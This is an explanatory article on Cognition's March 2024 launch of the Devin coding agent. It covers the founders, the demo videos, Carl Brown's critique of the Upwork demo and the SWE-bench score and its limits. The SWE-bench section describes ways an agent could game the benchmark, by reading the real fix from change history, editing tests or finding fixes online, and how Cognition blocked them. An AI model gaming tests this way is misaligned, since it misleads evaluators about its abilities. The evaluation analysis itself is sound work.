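# The launch of Devin, "the first AI software engineer", in March 2024

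## Cognition and its announcement of 12 March 2024

Devin is an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks. The American start-up Cognition, which many press reports then called Cognition Labs, announced it on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Cognition had about ten employees and no meaningful revenue, and until December 2024 only people and companies it chose could use Devin. Everyone else had to judge the product by a blog post, a set of short videos, a benchmark score and the accounts of a few early users. Calling Devin a software engineer was a large claim, because the AI tools that programmers already paid for were presented only as help for a person doing the job.

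### Coding assistants and agents

GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI built the best known of those tools, GitHub Copilot, which came out in 2021. Copilot runs inside the editor, the program in which a developer writes code. As the developer types, a large language model predicts the next line or few lines and displays them in grey, and the developer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. By early 2024 a chat panel could also explain a piece of code or draft a function. The developer still had to decide what to change and in which file, run the program, read the errors and try again. Gergely Orosz, in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, put Copilot's paying users in March 2024 at more than 1.3 million developers in 50,000 companies, and its price at $20 a month.

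An agent does much of the work that Copilot left to the developer. A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program carries out some of that text as instructions and returns the results to the model, which then chooses the next step. Suppose a user pastes in a link to an issue, a written bug report for a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model writes a command to download the project's repository, which contains its files and their change history. The program runs the command in a shell, the text window in which programmers type commands, and returns the output. The model then opens a file in an editor, changes some lines, runs the project's tests and checks which ones fail. It can look up the documentation for an unfamiliar library in a web browser. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops. All of this happens in a sandbox, a computer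 environment closed off from the user's own machine, so a bad command does little harm.

Devin's users delegate tasks instead of writing code with an assistant's help. Bloomberg's launch-day feature, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them*, gives the example of asking Devin to create a website that maps all the Italian restaurants in Sydney. Devin would search for the restaurants, collect their addresses, then build and publish the site. Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, made the same distinction in a later interview, Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*. He said that Copilot makes the person at the keyboard "a little bit faster", while with Devin the person delegates a task and the agent gets to work on it.

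### The founders and their medals

Wu founded the company with Steven Hao, the chief technology officer, and Walden Yan, the chief product officer. All three had been competitive programmers, and Cognition emphasized this. The relevant contest is the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly competition for school pupils. Contestants work alone and have five hours to solve three algorithmic problems on each of two days.

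Wu won gold at the IOI three times, in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Dean (2014), director of the American programme, recalled in *Team USA Brings Home the Gold from IOI 2014* that Wu reached a perfect score in two hours on the first day and three on the second. Dean wrote that Wu placed first, but *IOI (37 contests)*, CPHOF's table of past winners, lists Wu as tied for first with two others. Wu went on to Harvard and in 2017 co-founded Lunchclub, an AI-powered networking service, which Wu left in 2022.

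Hao has one gold medal from the International Olympiad in Informatics, won at the same 2014 contest, where 32 of the 311 contestants received gold. Yuan and Chen write in *Cognition*, a 2026 profile of the company for investors, that Hao came sixth. After a degree at MIT, Hao joined Scale AI, which helps others train AI systems, and was one of its leading engineers.

Yan, the youngest, won gold in 2020, finishing 19th of 343 contestants according to NUS Computing, which hosted the contest. Later profiles put the field at "nearly 400". Yan had co-founded a blockchain security start-up and spent the summer of 2023 working on Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. At the launch he asked Bloomberg to leave his status at Harvard vague because he had not yet talked to his parents about it. Later that month, Gong and Kukulowicz (2024) reported in *Five Harvard Students Just Won $100,000 From Peter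 Thiel* that Yan had won a Thiel Fellowship, which pays its holders on condition that they drop out.

That makes five gold medals for the three founders. The launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), credits ten to the "founding team". Some reports did not distinguish between the two groups. Orosz took the ten medals to mean that "the founders are excellent competitive programmers", which is true, but the figure covers the whole founding team. AoPS Wiki's *AoPS Community Awards* lists three golds for Neal Wu, Scott Wu's brother, and two for Andrew He. Both were early members of the team, and their five would bring the total to ten, though Cognition gave no breakdown and other combinations are possible.

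The medals show that the team was very good at solving fully specified problems whose answers could be checked automatically. But working engineers spend much of their time finding out what the problem is, so it is unclear how much the medals should count as evidence for Devin.

### When the company began, and who paid for it

Accounts of Cognition's age differ because they date it from different events. The Wall Street Journal's *A Peter Thiel-Backed AI Startup, Cognition Labs, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the founders first conceived it as a cryptocurrency company and began work on the product in 2023. The founding date usually given is November 2023, as in Mollman's *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* (2024). Turing Post traces that date to the founders' LinkedIn pages. It fits the start of their joint work around Thanksgiving,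 when the three rented an Airbnb, brought in friends and tried out ideas, at first with a separate agent for each person.

Bloomberg, however, wrote on launch day that Cognition had not officially existed as a corporation until two months earlier, which points to January 2024 for the legal entity. TrademarkDir's *COGNITION Trademark* is consistent with that, stating that the company first used its name in commerce on 4 January.

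Cognition announced Devin less than three months after its first major task, which *Codebreakers* (Shrivastava and Nieva, 2024) places just before Christmas 2023. The team had struggled for hours to set up a data server and let Devin try. Devin ran a series of commands that baffled Yan, then deleted a faulty system file that everyone had overlooked, and the server started working.

With the launch Cognition also disclosed a funding round of $21 million, led by Founders Fund, the venture capital firm that Peter Thiel started. The Wall Street Journal put the company's valuation in that round at $350 million. Wu's post thanked a list of supporters by name:

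- Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe
- the investors Elad Gil and Sarah Guo
- the Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré
- Eric Glyman and Karim Atiyeh, of the finance company Ramp
- Erik Bernhardsson, of the cloud computing company Modal
- Tony Xu, of DoorDash
- Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase

These investors know software, and their investment suggests that they took the team seriously. But they were not impartial. One of the launch videos shows Devin running an image model on Modal, and Ramp later became a Cognition customer.

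### The claims, one by one

Cognition announced Devin in a blog post by Wu and a thread on X. The post is titled "Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer". In one version, a second line under the title calls Devin "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". Another version has the same text without that line, but Quartz quoted the phrase within weeks of the launch, so it dates from around that time. In the thread, Cognition used the more modest term "autonomous agent".

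The post called Devin "fully autonomous", but Wu also described it as a teammate that reports progress, accepts feedback and works through design choices with the user. In one of the examples, Devin adds features to a website as the user asks for them. "Fully autonomous" therefore probably meant that Devin did not need a person to approve each step. Cognition offered the videos as evidence, having chosen and edited them itself.

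Wu wrote that Devin can carry out "complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions". This is a strong claim, because errors accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would finish a thousand steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and at 99% the chance is close to zero. An agent can work at that length only if it notices and fixes its own mistakes. Wu claimed that Devin fixes mistakes, and the videos show examples. But Cognition did not publish a log of a task with thousands of decisions or define what it counted as a decision.

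Wu also wrote that Devin can "learn over time". The closest thing to evidence for this is a video in which Devin reads a blog post and then uses a tool that was new to it, which is learning within a single job. Nothing in the launch material showed whether Devin got better from one job to the next for the same customer. The heading "Devin can train and fine tune its own AI models" is similarly loose. In the example beneath it, Devin sets up further training for a language model from a public research repository, not for the model Devin itself ran on.

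Cognition's best documented claim was that Devin had set a record on SWE-bench, a test built from real GitHub issues, by resolving 13.86% of the issues. Wu included a comparison with earlier models and a note on method, and promised a technical report.

The claim that Devin had passed job interviews does not appear in the blog post. In the thread, which Orosz quoted, Cognition wrote that Devin "has successfully passed practical engineering interviews from leading AI companies". It did not name the companies, publish the questions or answers, or say who marked them. Interviews "from" these companies could also mean two very different tests. The companies' own staff may have examined Devin, or Cognition's staff may have given it exercises that those companies set for applicants. The claim deserves no weight, because no evidence for it seems to have followed. Almost two years later, Yuan and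 Chen could still report the interviews only as something the company had claimed.

Finally, Wu wrote that Cognition had tried Devin on "real jobs" from Upwork, a website where clients post paid work for freelancers, and that Devin had managed those as well. His only evidence for these jobs was one video, in which Devin gets a computer vision model running and compiles a report. Wu did not say whether a client had accepted the work or paid for it, and critics soon disputed whether Devin had done what the client asked for.

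Orosz summed up the state of the evidence that March: "So far, all we have is video demos, and accounts of those with access".

### How far the word "first" holds

Agents that write and run code were about a year old by March 2024. AutoGPT, an open-source program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's model GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in a goal, the model split it into smaller tasks, and the program let the model search the web, write files and run code. AutoGPT often repeated steps without making progress. Other agents, built for software development, followed the same year. GPT Engineer produced a small codebase from a written description. MetaGPT gave copies of a model the roles of product manager, architect and engineer. Sweep turned GitHub issues into pull requests, the proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. Its makers called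 it an AI junior developer, a phrase similar to Cognition's. The makers of all four programs put their code online, so anyone could run them and find out where they failed.

Yuan and Chen defend the distinction, arguing that tools such as AutoGPT need a lot of outside arrangement before GPT-4 can finish a multi-step development task, whereas Cognition built Devin for such tasks, with long-term memory, a planning loop and a sandbox. Their argument has some merit, but the difference lies in the engineering around the model. Yuan and Chen themselves say that early versions of Devin relied on models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Cognition had used OpenAI's models. In his post, Wu credits "our advances in long-term reasoning and planning" and does not name an underlying model.

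In February 2024, before Cognition's announcement, the start-up Magic had already raised $117 million to build what it called a "superhuman software engineer". Most of the money came from Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the investor Daniel Gross. Cognition had a demo to show, whereas Orosz noted that Magic had shown neither a demo nor a product.

Cognition seems to have been the first company to combine a shell, an editor and a browser in one hosted workspace, let the user watch and interrupt, and call the product a software engineer, with a benchmark result well above what earlier models had reached. Earlier AI agents had already written programs and turned bug reports into fixes, so "first" is accurate only as a description of the product and how Cognition presented it. "Software engineer" is harder to defend. More than a year after the launch, Wu told Stripe, "We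 like to call Devin a junior engineer today", and listed its typical work as simple feature requests, fixes, version upgrades and documentation.

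## What the demo videos showed

Cognition released eight videos at launch. The main one lasts about two minutes and follows a single task from request to result. Six others each show a different kind of programming work, and the last shows a job from Upwork.

### The main video, step by step

In the main video, Wu asks Devin to compare the speed of Llama 2 at several companies that host it. Meta released this language model in 2023 for anyone to download, so many companies run it on their own machines and sell access. The comparison requires a program that sends each company the same prompt and times the answers. This isn't hard for a programmer, but it is tedious because each company has its own format for requests and replies.

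Devin starts by writing a plan. A language model chooses its next action from the text in front of it, and after many commands and error messages that text is long and cluttered. A written plan keeps the goal and the remaining steps in view. In *The Making of Devin*, a conference talk a few months after the launch, Wu (2024) explained that Devin revises the plan when it finds new information or gets feedback from the user.

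Devin then reads the companies' documentation in its browser, writes the code in its editor and runs it in the shell. When the code produces an unexpected error, Devin adds print statements, which display values as the program runs, such as the raw reply from one of the companies. Programmers have long debugged this way, but an agent depends on it more heavily because the model sees only the text that a running program returns. An error message may show that a value is missing but not what arrived in its place. Devin runs the code again and uses the logged values to fix the bug.

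Finally, Devin builds a website with the results and puts it online. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, wrote in *On Devin* (2024) that Devin did this "without even being directly asked".

Wu only makes the request, but users in other examples do more. In Wu's talk, a user called Bryce asks for a search bar, adds a request about its appearance while Devin is working, and tells Devin not to bother with testing. Devin reports trouble with the login process, then finishes the work and opens a pull request, which the team merged.

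The main video shows Devin turning a short request into a finished website and getting past a real obstacle on the way. It is weaker evidence that Devin's speed comparison between companies was accurate. Speed tests often go wrong without producing an error. A company can look slow because its answer was longer or because its servers were busy during the only run. A viewer would need the code and the raw timings to check for such problems.

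### What Cognition disclosed about the model

Cognition disclosed very little about how Devin worked, and reports that it relied on OpenAI's models came from outside the company. Mowshowitz noted in *On Devin* that Cognition was "not talking" about its breakthrough, and called this silence both safe and smart.

Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, later gave a partial account. It dates the breakthrough to late 2023, when Cognition's team realized that models like GPT-4, combined with reinforcement learning, could learn to reason through long software tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It is unclear from this account which model Cognition trained. OpenAI had not released GPT-4 for download, so Cognition could not have trained it on its own machines.

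In 2024, Cognition published a post about testing Devin with o1, OpenAI's new series of reasoning models. The *Devin* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, lists the underlying models as "variable, including OpenAI o1". Anthropic reports, on a page promoting its models, that Cognition's merged pull requests per week rose 3.5-fold after it adopted Claude Sonnet 3.6, a model from October 2024. Even allowing for promotional exaggeration, the increase suggests that much of Devin's ability depended on other companies' models. Devin probably ran on different models in the March videos than it did when it went on general sale in December.

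### The six shorter examples

Wu described six of the other videos in a line or two each:

| Task | What Devin had to start from | Outcome, according to Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Make images with hidden messages | A blog post about the technique | Devin runs ControlNet on Modal and produces the images |
| Build a Game of Life website | A user's requests, made one after another | Devin adds the features and puts the site online |
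| Maintain a competitive-programming book | The book's open-source code | Devin helps its owner, Andrew, find and fix bugs |
| Fine-tune a language model | A link to a research repository | Devin sets up the training |
| Deal with a GitHub issue | A link to the issue | Devin does the setup and gathers the context it needs |
| Fix a logarithm bug in sympy | An issue from the SWE-bench benchmark | Devin reproduces the bug, then writes and tests a fix |

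ControlNet is an add-on that makes an image generator follow a given shape, so it can hide the letters of a word in a landscape, for example. The Game of Life is a classic programming exercise in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many neighbours they have. SymPy is a Python library for algebra.

These examples vary in strength. The sympy fix is the easiest to judge, since an outsider can run the library's tests. The book's owner was also well placed to judge a fix to his own code, though he was probably Andrew He, who worked at Cognition. The fine-tuning example is weaker, because setting up a training run is a much smaller achievement than producing a better model.

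The videos are good evidence that Devin could sometimes do each of these things, but poor evidence of how often it succeeded. If an agent succeeds at one task in ten, a team that gives it 20 tasks has an 88% chance of at least one success to film (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 20), and would need about 80 attempts to collect eight successes. Cognition could have done that in a few days. It did not publish the number of attempts, the failures, the cost of the runs or the help that Devin received between cuts. Mowshowitz would assume by default that all demos were "supremely cherry-picked", which is the right starting point for any company's launch videos.

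Advertisements normally show the best runs, and viewers can allow for that. The complaint about the eighth video was that its description didn't match the footage, a problem viewers can't adjust for.

### The Upwork job

Cognition wrote in its launch thread, which Gergely Orosz quoted, that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork". The evidence was a video called "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle". According to its description, viewers would see Devin make money from such jobs.

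The client was Felipe, who runs a YouTube channel under the name Computer Vision Engineer. He wanted to use existing models that find damage, such as cracks and potholes, in pictures of roads. The models were in a public repository, but he had not managed to get matching versions of the software they needed. In his three-sentence post, which appears in 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, he said he was looking to "make inferences" with the models, which means running them on new images. He would pay for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", a computer rented from Amazon's cloud service. He also asked applicants for an estimate.

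Cognition gave Devin the first sentence and told it to figure the job out. It left out the second sentence, which said that Felipe wanted instructions and that they had to work on Amazon's cloud. Devin downloaded the repository, wrote and debugged code until a model ran, sampled the results and compiled a report. This was a reasonable response to the request it received, but not what Felipe had asked for.

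### Carl Brown's analysis

Carl Brown, a veteran software developer, published a critique in April 2024 on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. He had gone through the Upwork video frame by frame and done the client's task himself. Brown uses AI coding tools in his own work and found some of what Devin did "kind of impressive", but he objected to how Cognition had presented it.

Brown began with the mismatch between the job and the result. 80 Level blames Cognition for it, since Devin could not have followed an instruction it was never given. Working out what a client needs is a large part of freelance work, and in this demo a person did that part and got it wrong, so the video doesn't show whether Devin could have handled the full request.

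Brown found that Devin was repairing its own mistakes in the video, although a viewer would naturally assume that the errors were in the client's repository. Some of the files it fixed did not exist there, because Devin had created them. Some of the mistakes were of a kind that a human programmer would be unlikely to make. Brown recalled in his newsletter in February 2025 that the finding had surprised him, because he had thought it reasonable to expect a language model to debug real code.

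The Upwork video appeared to show Devin repairing someone else's code, but Devin was fixing its own errors, as it also did in the Llama 2 video. There is nothing wrong with that, and programmers do it all the time. But repairing a stranger's code is a different skill, because the programmer first has to understand what someone else intended.

Most of Devin's code was also unnecessary. Brown found that the instructions in the repository's README, the file that explains how to use a project, still worked after he changed one line. The task only required following them and running a couple of existing scripts. Devin wrote its own code instead, and Brown thought some of it was poor. For instance, it used a low-level loop to read a file, though Python's standard library has a simpler way. It also ran a command that takes the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those, which leaves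 the same five lines. The long plan with its completed check boxes made the work look harder than it was.

The README finding also helps explain the client's request. Felipe was stuck on software versions, a problem an experienced developer could fix quickly. A page of tested instructions would have solved it, and he could have reused them on any new machine.

The edited video makes the job look quick, but the timestamps in Devin's chat window span many hours and run into the next day. Brown did the task in about 36 minutes. The timestamps give only an upper limit on Devin's working time, because they include any time it spent waiting for a person.

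Brown's most serious charge was that the video's description lied by promising paid work. The footage shows no client accepting anything and no payment. Felipe later made his own video about what Devin had got wrong, so he very probably did not pay for the result. Cognition may have completed other jobs on Upwork, as the plural in its thread implies, but it offered no evidence of them.

Santo (2024), in the podcast Changelog News, quoted Brown's reasons for bothering with all this. Brown thought Devin's performance unsurprising for the AI of the time. He made the video because the company had lied in the description, because many people had repeated the claim uncritically, and because it had led people without technical knowledge to believe that AI might soon replace programmers. His critique spread widely within days. The Information covered it in an article by Palazzolo, *When Does ‘Fake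 It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?*

### The replies

Some developers defended Cognition in the online discussion that followed. One argued that the footage contained no lies. They said the false claim was in the description, which someone in marketing had probably written, and the engineer who narrated the video might have had no say in it. This is a fair point about who was to blame, but it does little to excuse the company, because Cognition made much the same claim in its launch thread and Wu repeated it under his own name in the blog post.

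Another reply was that even if Devin takes a day to do an hour's task, it may still cost far less than an engineer, and the user can do something else in the meantime. Slowness alone is a weak objection to an agent that works unattended, but someone has to read the code before relying on it. In this case a competent developer needed 36 minutes for the whole job, so spending half an hour reviewing Devin's unneeded files would have used up nearly all the time saved. The argument is stronger for long tasks with results that are quick to check.

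Critics also disagreed about how Cognition had picked the job. The machine learning engineer Devansh noticed the words "road damage" in the search box on Upwork, which suggests that Cognition had searched for this kind of task. 80 Level reported the point but added that companies often choose specific examples for promotional material. The selection matters mainly because Wu had presented the video as a test on "real jobs". If Cognition picked a job to suit Devin, the video is weak evidence of how Devin would perform on typical Upwork jobs.

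Cognition does not seem to have published an answer to Brown's specific points, but there are signs that it retreated in some way. On 18 April 2024, Orosz headlined an item in *The Pulse #90* "Devin reversing ambitious claims", and his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, summarized it as saying that the "world's first AI developer" was toning down expectations. Neither line identifies the claims that Cognition had reversed, so they do not show that it withdrew the one about Upwork.

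The video still impressed some people who knew of the critique. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, an account of their trial at the research lab Answer.AI, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) called the early demos "compelling" and said Devin had completed an Upwork "bounty" on its own. They mentioned only in a footnote that Brown's video had decisively debunked the demo.

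## The score of 13.86% on SWE-bench

A benchmark score includes failures as well as successes, which avoids the main weakness of the demo videos. Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a random sample of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 4.80% for the best earlier result it knew of. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had released the benchmark five months earlier, and Cognition had no part in designing it.

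### How a SWE-bench task works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from the history of 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the machine learning library scikit-learn. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved a GitHub issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

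For each task, the system gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. Without seeing the tests, it must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The scoring program applies the patch, adds the tests from the original pull request and runs them. It also runs older tests, typically about 50, to check that the rest of the project still works. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. Nobody reads the code, so its quality does not otherwise affect the score.

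The average SWE-bench repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix changed 33 lines in one or two files. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding the code to change.

### How Cognition tested Devin

Cognition published its method three days after the launch, in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). To save time, it tested Devin on 570 tasks, a random quarter of the benchmark. For each task, it installed the software the project needed, then gave Devin the repository and a standard prompt with the issue text. Devin then worked without help for up to 45 minutes and could stop sooner.

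An agent can cheat in ways that a plain language model can't. Devin could have looked up the real fix in the repository's change history, so Cognition deleted every change after the starting point and removed the link through which Devin could have downloaded them. Devin could also have edited the tests to make them pass, so Cognition reset the test files before scoring.

Devin resolved 79 of the 570 tasks, or 13.86%. Because the tasks were a random sample, this figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 17%. The two decimal places mean little, but even the bottom of the range is more than twice the best earlier score.

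One of the successes was scikit-learn 10870. The issue suggested adding a particular line just before the end of a function, and Devin added it as written, but the line used a variable that had not yet been defined. Devin then copied the test code from the issue into the project's tests, ran them, saw the errors and corrected its fix. A model limited to its first attempt would have failed. Cognition noted as a weakness that Devin had followed the issue very closely even though the issue was wrong.

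Devin failed scikit-learn 10774, which asked for a new option in the code that loads each of the library's datasets. It made the change for several datasets, including one that the human developers had left out, but it missed two others. Some of the tests failed, so Devin got no credit. A reviewer who noticed the two missing datasets could probably have had the change finished soon afterwards, and in that sense the score understates how useful Devin was. But a user who didn't check Devin's work would have merged an incomplete change.

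### An uneven comparison

Both of the earlier scores belong to Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. It resolved 4.80% of the tasks when the researchers told it which files to edit, and 1.96% when a keyword search chose the files. In a footnote to the launch post, Wu wrote that "all other models were assisted", meaning that they were told which files to edit. This was wrong for the 1.96% score, and the error made Devin's lead look more impressive than it was. Cognition's technical report labels both scores correctly.

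Claude 2's score of 1.96% was a weak baseline. According to the retrieval figures Jimenez and colleagues published, the keyword search at the setting used for that score found none of the files that needed changing in about 65% of the tasks, so Claude 2 had little chance of solving those tasks.

A bigger difference was that Devin could test its code and try again, whereas in both baselines Claude 2 wrote a single patch without running anything. The gap between 13.86% and 4.80% therefore reflects both the advantage of working as an agent and anything Cognition did better than other agent developers. Cognition acknowledged that neither baseline was strictly comparable, and chose the higher one for its chart.

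Cognition reported that 72% of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes, and interpreted this as a sign that repeated attempts help. This is weak evidence of how much the agent method helped, because some of that time may have been spent on slow tests or slow replies from the model, and Cognition gave no figure for the failed runs.

In a second experiment, Cognition gave Devin the tests along with the issue, and Devin solved 23% of 100 sampled tasks. The sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 31%, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Tests let an agent check its own work. In one of the newly solved tasks, Devin added a print statement, ran the test and used the output to find the fix. But tests can also reveal part of the answer. Another newly solved task, django 16983, requires an error message whose exact wording Devin could not have known from the issue.

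### SWE-agent and the size of the agent effect

Better evidence came from SWE-agent, an open-source agent that several of SWE-bench's creators built at Princeton. They released it on 2 April 2024 (noze, *SWE-agent*), three weeks after Cognition announced Devin. Its first reported score was 12.29%, according to The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI*. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) then reported 12.47%, or 286 of the full 2,294 tasks, in *SWE-agent*. Both scores fall within Devin's sampling range, so they do not show that Devin was better.

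SWE-agent gives a model a small set of commands designed for it. The model sees at most 100 lines of a file at a time, and a search with too many results returns a request to be more specific. If an edit would cause a syntax error, SWE-agent discards the edit and shows the model the error.

Because Yang and colleagues named their models, their results separate the agent method from the model:

| System | Can it run code and try again? | Tasks resolved |
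|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with keyword search | No | 1.31% |
| Claude 2 with keyword search | No | 1.96% |
| Claude 3 Opus with keyword search | No | 3.79% |
| Claude 2, knowing the files | No | 4.80% |
| SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 10.46% |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 12.47% |
| Devin (570 tasks) | Yes | 13.86% |

GPT-4 Turbo resolved more than nine times as many tasks inside SWE-agent as it did with one attempt and a keyword search. On an easier set of 300 tasks, Yang and colleagues also tested it with an ordinary shell that had no special commands. It resolved 2.67% with a single attempt, 11% with the shell and 18% with SWE-agent. Most of Devin's lead over the baselines probably therefore came from letting a model run code and try again, which other teams could also do. Cognition did it slightly earlier, but a small academic group almost matched its result with a model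 that anyone could pay to use.

Another research system, *MAGIS* (2024), used GPT-4 in several roles, such as manager, developer and tester. It scored 13.94%, but it had the advantage of being given the files to edit and comments from the discussion of the original fix. Without those comments it scored 10.28%. Its developers also compared it with Devin on 140 tasks that both had attempted, using the code edits Cognition had published. *MAGIS* solved 21 and Devin 18, too small a difference to rank them even if the conditions had been equal.

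Progress looked so fast in the spring of 2024 that a commenter on the forum LessWrong made, and lost, an even-odds bet with a friend that an agent would reach 80% on SWE-bench within six months.

### Limits of the score

Even a perfect programmer might not have reached 80%, because some tests check for details that the issue does not mention. The error message in django 16983 is one example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives another from the code-checking tool Pylint, where the tests import a function called "get_annotation". A programmer who fixed the problem without creating a function of that name would still fail. Flaws like these lower every system's score, so Devin may have fixed more than 13.86% of the issues correctly.

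Training data could have had the opposite effect. The 12 projects are public and popular, and Cognition acknowledged that Devin's underlying models had trained on data from them. It replied that the baselines had the same advantage. This is a fair defense of the comparison, but it doesn't show how Devin would do on a company's private code. Evidence from the time suggests the effect was small. Jimenez and colleagues found that most models did about as well on issues from 2023 as on older ones. GPT-4 was an exception, solving 1.96% of the older tasks in a smaller sample and none of the newer ones. But Yang and colleagues found no link between an issue's age and SWE-agent's success.

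Devin also had a web browser, so it could have found the original fix online. Cognition's staff checked the successful runs by hand to rule this out, but outsiders cannot verify that check because the published edits don't show which pages Devin visited. The count of 79 is easier to verify, because anyone could rerun the tests using the edits and scoring program that Cognition released.

The score also covers a narrow kind of work. All the tasks are in Python, and Cognition noted that many successful edits on the benchmark change a single line. Someone had already described each problem, and the project had tests to check the answer. The score does not estimate how many freelance jobs Devin could finish, although some commentators used it that way.

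### Where SWE-bench stands in late 2026

Few people now quote scores on the full set of 2,294 tasks. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks so that OpenAI could remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. Scores on this subset are not directly comparable with Devin's because it excludes many of the impossible tasks.

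The Verified set became the usual measure of progress in AI coding, and scores rose quickly. According to the news list on SWE-bench's website, a 100-line Python agent reached 65% in July 2025. Models had improved enough to work without the elaborate support that SWE-agent had given GPT-4 Turbo. The site's default ranking now runs every model in the same small agent, which avoids the problem with Cognition's comparison. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

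By then OpenAI had stopped using the Verified set. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models had often failed. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), about 16% of the benchmark, and judged those tasks extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that failed all 82 could score no more than 84%, so Claude Mythos 5, at 95.5%, must have passed most of them. A strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the way a project names things, but memorization probably helped too. OpenAI got three recent models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reproduce details of the original fixes.

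OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice as well within months. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict, while others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

Laboratories still publish SWE-bench scores. Anthropic included four versions of the benchmark in its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added notes about memorization to their results but still report them. It calls for every score to come with an audit of the benchmark and a second score on its cleanest tasks. Both would also have helped readers in 2024, when Cognition mentioned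 the impossible wording in django 16983 but did not estimate how many tasks had the same problem.

Cognition now makes one of the benchmarks that laboratories use instead. For its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The tasks test whether a change is good enough to merge, including whether it follows the project's conventions and fixes every instance of a bug. Scores are much lower on this kind of test. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on an earlier version of FrontierCode. In Cognition's October results for version 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%. Two weeks later, Anthropic used version 2.0 in its own launch comparison, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% (Franzen,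 *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

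## The reaction, the waitlist and what users found

Ashlee Vance, who wrote Bloomberg's launch-day feature, had tried Devin himself. According to Freethink's *Startup unveils “world’s first” complete AI software engineer*, Devin built Vance a website from scratch in five to ten minutes, and he judged it "well ahead of the other coding assistants in many respects". Devin recreated the early video game Pong about as quickly.

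These were small, familiar projects. One commenter on Slashdot objected that ChatGPT could easily write Pong. ChatGPT could write the code, but a user would still have had to run it, fix it and put it online, and Devin did those steps itself. Vance's test therefore supports the claim that Devin could complete a simple job, which is a much smaller claim than the one in the feature's headline, that an AI could do its makers' jobs for them.

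Another Slashdot commenter suspected that the Upwork claim was true only if someone had first talked to the client and worked out what the job description meant. A month later, Carl Brown supported this suspicion by showing that Cognition had given Devin only part of the client's request.

### Praise and fear on X

In the Wired article *Forget Chatbots. AI Agents Are the Future* (2024), Will Knight took Devin as a sign that the industry was moving from chatbots to agents. Knight reported that Devin had "wowed investors and engineers on X". He warned that staged demos are hard to judge but found the range of tasks impressive.

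Patrick Collison of Stripe wrote that the videos "aren't just cherrypicked demos" and that he had found Devin very impressive in practice. Unlike most people discussing Devin, he had used it, but he had also invested in Cognition. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it the first demo of any agent that seemed to reach human level and work reliably, though a demo can't show that an agent works reliably.

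Mckay Wrigley, an early user, posted roughly half an hour of work with Devin, which was better evidence than Cognition's edited clips. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the session did not look cherry-picked, but he noted that Wrigley was enthusiastic about everything in AI and that people are more likely to publish sessions that go well.

Some of the praise repeated Cognition's mistakes. One user made the same error as Wu's footnote, writing that the benchmark result was even better in the fine print because all the other models had been guided and Devin had not.

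Many programmers were frightened. Technology companies had been laying off staff since the previous year, and one user on X said there was "no way" that companies would not choose Devin over people. On Slashdot, a reader called ahbond predicted that within a year or two AI would handle 99% of tickets, the task records used by software teams, and engineers would manage between ten and a thousand bots. Wrigley instead told people to learn to code, because it would make Devin more useful to them.

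### Orosz's doubts

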